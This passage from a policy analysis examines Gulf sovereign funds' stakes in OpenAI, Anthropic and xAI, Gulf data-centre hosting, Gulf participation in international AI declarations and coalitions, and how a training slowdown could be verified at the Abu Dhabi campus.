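Their shares in Western AI companies give the Gulf funds almost no formal control. If Emirati funds put the full $10 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, they would get 0.8% of the company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its business arm, and Musk controls xAI.

Anthropic's founders protected their control even more thoroughly before the company's stock-market listing on 19 November. According to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the draft prospectus, the founders and employees together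 can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. A Gulf fund with a far smaller holding could not outvote the founders.

But votes are a poor measure of influence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Amazon and Google can't vote, yet Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them over roughly the next decade, and cloud marketplaces bring in about 44% of its revenue. If investors can sway Anthropic through money alone, these companies have far more financial leverage over it than Gulf investors do.

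#### The next funding round

A developer that expects to ask an investor for more money has a reason to keep that investor happy. The Gulf's influence most plausibly comes from this incentive, because its funds supply a large part of some funding rounds even though they own little of the companies. For example, $10 billion would buy 0.8% of OpenAI but would cover a third of the $30 billion it wanted to raise.

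Influence of this kind grows when other investors hesitate, as they did this autumn. OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing until next year at the earliest, citing its focus on AI safety. The delay leaves it dependent for longer on the few private investors that can invest billions of dollars, including MGX.

Anthropic is less exposed. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which was to raise another $81 billion, and Google, Nvidia and others bought $26 billion of shares alongside it. Lichtenberg names no Gulf fund among the buyers in that private sale. Anthropic also has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so it will need much more money, but it can now raise some from the public. The listing also makes it harder to keep Gulf governments out, because their funds can now buy shares on the exchange without the company's permission.

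#### Gulf data centres

A host country's influence over an AI company depends on how easily the company could move its computing elsewhere. OpenAI has far more capacity under contract in the United States than in Abu Dhabi, so it could refuse an Emirati request and lose little computing power. It would lose customers, though, because government work that has to stay on Emirati chips can't move to the United States.

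xAI's position will be different if HUMAIN finishes its planned site of more than 500 MW. HUMAIN would then be xAI's landlord, a shareholder in its parent company and its partner in the national rollout of Grok. SpaceX is large enough to survive a quarrel, but moving a cluster that size would take many months. For now the site doesn't exist and the dependence is a forecast.

### What the developers said when they took the money

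In 2024, when FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would now seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that taking the money would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

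Amodei argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He wanted a narrow, purely financial investment and still opposed large training clusters in the region, since a government that controls the hardware could use it for military advantage.

In the memo, Amodei also wrote that he expected investors to gain some "soft power" from the implied promise of future money, and he worried that the largest sums might come with requests attached. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and refusing any such requests.

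So far Anthropic seems to have kept to the distinction. QIA invested two months later and MGX the following February, but Anthropic has announced no data centre in the Gulf. It is also not on BIS's list of approved entities for the UAE, which includes the American companies OpenAI and xAI. Customers may still reach its models through Amazon's or Google's data centres in the region.

OpenAI has presented its Gulf deals as a public good. It described Stargate UAE as a way to help allies build AI on democratic foundations, in coordination with the US government. In November, Altman praised the UAE for setting "a bold, global standard for AI integration", and his published statement did not mention safety or the money. xAI is not known to have explained why it accepted Gulf capital.

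### Does Gulf capital weaken safety commitments?

One argument that Gulf investment affects AI safety is that it speeds up the race between developers. Each company says that it would prefer more time to make its models safe but can't slow down while its rivals keep going. Investment pays for the chips they all need to keep going, and MGX has shares in at least three competitors: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On this view, MGX's capital affects safety even though MGX has no vote on safety decisions, because it gives the companies less time to make them.

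Amodei's memo supports part of this argument, since he wrote that how easily Anthropic can stay at the frontier depends on Gulf money. How much that money speeds up the race as a whole depends on whether other investors would have provided it instead, as they probably would in a boom. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and removing $10 billion from that round would hardly have delayed it. In November, when OpenAI was cutting its price, the same $10 billion would have been much harder to replace. Alexander estimates that this sum would pay for 0.5 to 1 GW of data centres.

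Defenders of the investments reply that minority holders have no say over safety decisions. This is formally true, and there is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has asked a developer to weaken a test or release a model early. Their reply addresses the fear of interference, but not the argument that the investments speed up AI development.

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after closing the funding round that MGX co-led, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on and governments did not act. Nothing in the public record connects MGX to the decision, and the explanation fits what Anthropic has said since. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as showing that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s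 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the same filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Competition is enough to explain the change without shareholder pressure, though Gulf money helps sustain that competition.

There is better evidence of Gulf influence on what a chatbot may say. Semafor reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI's published approach to local versions is to tell users when it has left something out to comply with the law. If it does so in the UAE, users there will know what kind of content is missing. But the UAE version would be a concession to a customer, which G42 could have sought even if MGX owned no shares in OpenAI.

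MGX could also improve safety by asking the three rival developers it holds shares in for the same outside testing before it joins their next funding rounds. Because it has a stake in all three, it gains less than most investors from any one of them winning. No one has reported that MGX has made such a request.

### Money for safety work itself

Very little Gulf money is known to go to AI safety. The clearest example is a responsible AI foundation that Microsoft, G42 and MBZUAI launched in Abu Dhabi in 2025 to promote good practice in the Middle East and developing countries. They have not published its budget. Most of the remaining spending goes to salaries and computing time at MBZUAI and QCRI, and to the Emirati testing laboratory.

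If Gulf institutions employed, as a rough guess, 50 full-time safety researchers at a total cost of $400,000 each, they would spend $20 million a year. That is 0.5% to 1% of the cost of the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus, which Alexander estimates at $2 billion to $4 billion. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the share to only 1% to 2%.

Safety research is cheap everywhere, so the gap is easier to close. The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, had £27 million (about $36 million) to give out in early 2026. Its named backers include governments, charities, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none are from the Gulf. The whole fund would pay for 2 to 4 MW of data centre capacity and is less than 0.1% of what MGX raised this year.

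The Gulf investors have not obtained access to models for their testers either. OpenAI's November agreements, as announced, cover government services, investment, sales of its models and energy. Letting Emirati specialists examine a new model before release would have cost OpenAI little money and given Abu Dhabi access that its shares do not provide.

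## International agreements and coalitions on AI

Besides buying shares in AI developers, the Gulf states have sought influence over AI through agreements between governments. The UAE has joined the most. Saudi Arabia signed the early safety declarations and Qatar joined the American supply-chain group, but neither has done both.

| Arrangement | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
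| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI, 2025 | Member of BRICS | Invited to BRICS, membership unconfirmed | Not a member | Member of BRICS |
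| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | Signed January 2026 | No signature known | Signed January 2026 | Outside |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Outside |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2026 | In the dialogue; a professor in Abu Dhabi sits on the panel | In the dialogue | In the dialogue | In the dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | No signature known | No signature known | No signature known | Founder |

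Most of these signatures commit a government to very little. Only the World AI Cooperation Organization rests on a treaty of its own.

### Safety agreements

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that signed its declaration accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together and to write national policies that include safety testing. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit and surveys the evidence.

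At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work with companies to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, but they set none themselves. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute therefore promised more there than their own government did. Later summits moved away from safety. The Paris statement of February 2025 deals mostly with access, energy use and jobs, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit a year later concentrated on spreading AI's benefits.

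Joint testing requires more of a government than signing a declaration. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods. In one 2025 exercise they tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Kiswahili but not Arabic. Gulf researchers could add Arabic, since Arabic testing is their strength. A Gulf government would first need an official body able to run such tests, and it would have to share the results even when a national model did poorly.

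Saudi Arabia has also joined a broader forum, the Global Partnership on AI, hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies (Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*). The partnership has 46 member countries plus the EU, and its experts work on "human-centric and trustworthy AI" (OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*). This is policy work and does not give Riyadh test results from frontier models.

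### The UN panel and dialogue

All 193 UN member states met at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and makes no rules. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Governments were the only group to rank building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

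The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. It reports annually on the evidence, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the findings. One member is Tuka Alhanai, a computer engineer at NYU Abu Dhabi. The UAE foreign ministry's *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) describes her as one of two representatives of the Arab region. Members serve as individuals, however, so her seat brings Gulf research into the panel's work without giving the Emirati government a vote. In the same statement, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said the UAE wanted AI governance to "mitigate risks while maximizing opportunities".

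### Supply-chain coalitions

Pax Silica is a group of countries, led by the US State Department, whose members aim to supply one another with chips, critical minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calls it "an economic security coalition" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Qatar became the eighth country to sign the Pax Silica declaration on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the UAE signed later that month. By August the declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026)).

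The declaration is non-binding and encourages members to work together on each layer of the supply chain. A separate statement in June had 35 signatories, including Bahrain, which had not joined the group. It commits signatories to pro-innovation regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and cooperation on trusted chip supplies, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the agreement as pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A Gulf signatory that later required dangerous-capability tests might have to explain how they fit that commitment.

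On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including the UAE and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a shared understanding of which AI technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection. It also proposes working groups on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not among the ten signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

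Supply-chain and safety coalitions overlap only in their concern with the security of chips and data centres. If British testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, colleagues in the network of safety institutes could repeat the test and compare results. If a port closure left a chip factory short of a gas it needs, the factory could look for another supplier through Pax Silica.

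Pax Silica's budget is also small. The State Department plans three grant-style agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million, or 0.3% of Alexander's lowest estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus. Participants in the Brookings discussion asked what the group had to offer without a public roadmap. They reported that many members wanted assurances about access to American frontier models after Washington held back the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so membership evidently does not guarantee access.

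Qatar's government expects membership in Pax Silica to strengthen its partnerships in semiconductors and computing, according to Arab News' *Qatar joins US-led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). Saudi Arabia's absence doesn't necessarily mean it refused to join. Helberg held first talks with Riyadh in January and pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal (Gulf News' *Major move*).

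### Bodies that include China

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. The Chinese government wants the organization to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in developing countries. Speakers at a Brookings discussion saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

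Oman is the only Gulf Arab founder of the Global AI Cooperation Organisation; its technology under-secretary signed in Shanghai (Oman's Foreign Ministry, *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation*, 2026). Iran signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), the same month it fired on the UAE and Qatar. Iran's participation gives the UAE and Qatar a reason to stay out, apart from any American displeasure.

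The UAE belongs to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Iran. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that put the United Nations at the centre of rule-making. They asked members to support that process but didn't require them to test or report anything.

### Does hosting compute bring a say in the rules?

Hosting data centres gives a country influence over AI rules only if it controls them, can refuse service, and is hard to replace. Gulf plans often assume that developers and governments will have to listen to the countries where AI runs. This assumption starts from the claim in *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) that compute is scarce and "multiplies power for whoever controls it", but a country can host data centres without controlling them.

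#### Control

The UAE controls the land, electricity and permits at the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies will control their own buildings, chips and models there and remain subject to US law. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of Gulf dependence on foreign technology, notes that American courts can demand records of what users ask an AI system from any operator headquartered in the US, wherever its servers are. If the Emirati national oil company used such a system to plan its trading, its questions could reveal production forecasts and hedging strategies, and an American court could demand the records.

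G42's own data centres give the UAE more control, at least until the company's licence-free access to chips expires in April 2027. Becoming a US company, as Washington wants, would probably put G42 further under US law, so it cannot easily maximise both its chip supply and its independence.

#### Refusing service

A host government can always cut power to a data center. If the UAE asked OpenAI to let Emirati specialists test a model before it ran in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI refused, the government could disconnect the first 200 MW. OpenAI would lose its Emirati customers and capacity equal to 2% of the 10 GW campus it has leased in the United States. The UAE would lose a tenant, and other companies would be more hesitant to use the remaining 4.8 GW. Washington could also stop further chip exports to the UAE.

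Threatening to disconnect a tenant is weak leverage, and a host government can set terms more effectively before the tenant signs, by making testing a condition of a permit. A modest request, such as a month's access for ten cleared specialists, might succeed because refusing would hurt the developer more than agreeing. The American government's framework, under an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary and gives it up to 30 days with a model before release, so an Emirati demand for more would look ambitious.

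Saudi Arabia would have more bargaining power with xAI if HUMAIN finished the planned flagship site, but for now the US government decides on each shipment of chips to the kingdom.

#### Being hard to replace

According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Writing before the war, Soliman thought the six Gulf states could take 5% to 10% of new AI chips over the next decade. Even at the top of that range, the Gulf would usefully add to American capacity but not replace it.

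The Carnegie model of data-centre finances gives a rough estimate of how much a UAE site is worth to a tenant that could use an American one instead. Before the war, a 100 MW site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than a $10 billion American one, so a tenant that cared only about money would have made concessions worth up to $350 million to be there. After a short war, the American site is worth more, and the tenant would want a discount of about $170 million to choose the UAE. The UAE has more bargaining power over a tenant already in place, because building elsewhere takes about two years, but that power shrinks as American sites open.

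Rivalry between Gulf states weakens their position further. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* contrasts AI with oil, where producers have periodically coordinated through OPEC. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building competing data centres, so a tenant that dislikes the terms in Abu Dhabi can ask for better ones in Riyadh.

Qatar is harder to replace as a supplier of helium and gas than as a host of AI data centres. It produces over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the liquefied natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. Taiwan makes more than 70% of the most advanced chips. Qatar has tens of megawatts of data centres, so losing one of its gas terminals could disrupt AI more than switching off every chip it hosts. The war also affects these exports, because they pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

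Kenya and Singapore helped found the network of AI safety institutes, although neither hosts compute on the scale the Gulf plans. Energy and capital did make the UAE and Qatar attractive to Pax Silica. So far, Gulf resources have brought influence over supply chains, while a role in AI testing has gone to governments that invested in institutes or that the network's founders wanted for other reasons.

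### Could a slowdown cover Abu Dhabi?

Proposals to slow frontier AI would test the hosting question in practice. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

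An American law on AI developers could still apply to OpenAI or xAI in the Gulf, because the duty would fall on the company. It would not automatically cover a non-American developer that rented chips there, or G42 or HUMAIN if they trained their own frontier models. None of these developers is close to the frontier today, but a lasting slowdown would give them time to catch up.

The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could already train a frontier model, which California's safety law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A GB300 does roughly 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second in the 16-bit format. If 70,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, a fairly ordinary rate in practice, the site would do 7 × 10^19 a second and pass the threshold in about 17 days. Quarterly inspections could therefore miss an entire training run.

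Inspections would need the UAE's consent, since American officials have no right to enter buildings there. The existing export control staff could count chips, but they would need a mandate to ask about training. As a condition of staying on the approved-entity list, BIS could require operators to declare large training runs in advance and log which chips worked together and for how long. Electricity records would help check the logs, because a large training run tends to draw heavy power for weeks, while demand from ordinary users rises and falls with the time of day. Inspectors would also need access to any military sites, or at least a trusted count of the chips in them.

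The 60-to-90-day wait is much harder to check from Abu Dhabi. A model helping researchers looks like a model answering customers from outside the building. The evidence would be in the developer's internal records and with its staff, most of whom are in California. Inspectors in the Gulf could do the most good by confirming that nobody is hiding a training run there and leaving the rest to regulators where the developer is headquartered.

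The closest known proposal comes from the UAE, although it was meant to prevent chip smuggling and misuse. In February 2026 G42 offered an assurance system that uses cryptographic tokens to continuously track the location, control and authorised use of American chips, in place of periodic audits. G42 presented it as a model for other Pax Silica members, and the UAE proposed a similar platform for the whole group. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) says the system already gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility", but Almheiri is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, and no outside test of the system is public.

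Such a system could support a slowdown if it recorded the size of each job as well as who ran it, and if it covered the American tenants' buildings, where the largest runs are likely to happen. The idea has some local support, since the Dubai policy brief that proposed an Emirati safety institute included ways to verify commitments among the institute's tasks. Washington is piloting a platform to speed up and trace shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. The platform may later extend to other Pax Silica members, but it would not record what the chips are used to train.

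Abu Dhabi might have less to lose from a slowdown than it seems, because limits on training would leave demand for inference largely intact. If it refused to take part, it could attract developers trying to escape American limits, but only for a while, because Washington could stop new chip shipments. The chips already installed would still work.

### Partner, hedger or neutral host?

Emirati officials describe their country as a firm American partner. Almheiri wrote in July that on AI the UAE was "all in on the United States". Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, said that AI's future must rest on "trust and resilient global partnerships". Soliman supports this alignment in a 2025 report, arguing that a Gulf hub built on US technology would help Washington outcompete China in Africa and South Asia.

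Progress has been slower than some officials expected. Almheiri expected the Abu Dhabi campus to bring 500 MW online in 2026, but engineers were only testing the first 200 MW in December. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told a May conference that Gulf states were trying to make themselves indispensable while export controls and Iranian attacks held them back (Bhakta (2026), in *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*).

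*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* makes the case that the Gulf is hedging. The UAE accepted American conditions on G42, yet it has committed between $35.4 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France, some of it alongside Mistral, and MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on a Chinese model. Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei in its phone networks while buying American chips. These choices give each government alternatives, but according to the paper, they probably don't amount to independence. The size of the French commitment supports that view, since it is only 2.5% to 4% of the UAE's $1.4 trillion economic framework with the United States, though that framework covers much more than AI.

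Hedging between the United States and China describes Saudi Arabia's approach better than the UAE's. Saudi Arabia has kept more Chinese suppliers and signed fewer American-led declarations. As far as has been publicly announced, it has not joined the Chinese-led organisation, which is also consistent with hedging.

A Gulf state could also host talks or joint testing between rivals. Semafor's headline for Martin (2026), *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, gave Saudi Arabia that label, but the article describes HUMAIN's hope that the kingdom can join the United States and China as an AI superpower. That is a different ambition, since Switzerland is useful as a host partly because it doesn't compete with its guests.

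Gulf states have experience hosting diplomatic talks. The United States and the Taliban signed their 2020 agreement in Doha, and American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in February 2025. AI talks would require little more than that experience and both sides' agreement to attend.

Joint testing is harder because both sides would have to trust the testing site. A Chinese developer would hesitate to put private weights on chips that American officials can monitor, and an American developer would not send an unreleased model to a site with Huawei equipment. Models with published weights avoid this problem. An Emirati laboratory could download several Chinese models and test them itself, as MBZUAI did when it compared K2-Horizon with three of them, so no Chinese company would have to rent chips. The best American models are closed, so the laboratory would learn much more about Chinese models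 than American ones unless OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to take part.

The war also makes it harder for Abu Dhabi or Doha to serve as a neutral venue, because Iran has attacked the UAE and Qatar as American allies. Oman may be a better venue for talks with China because it has signed the Shanghai agreement and has long carried messages between Washington and Tehran.
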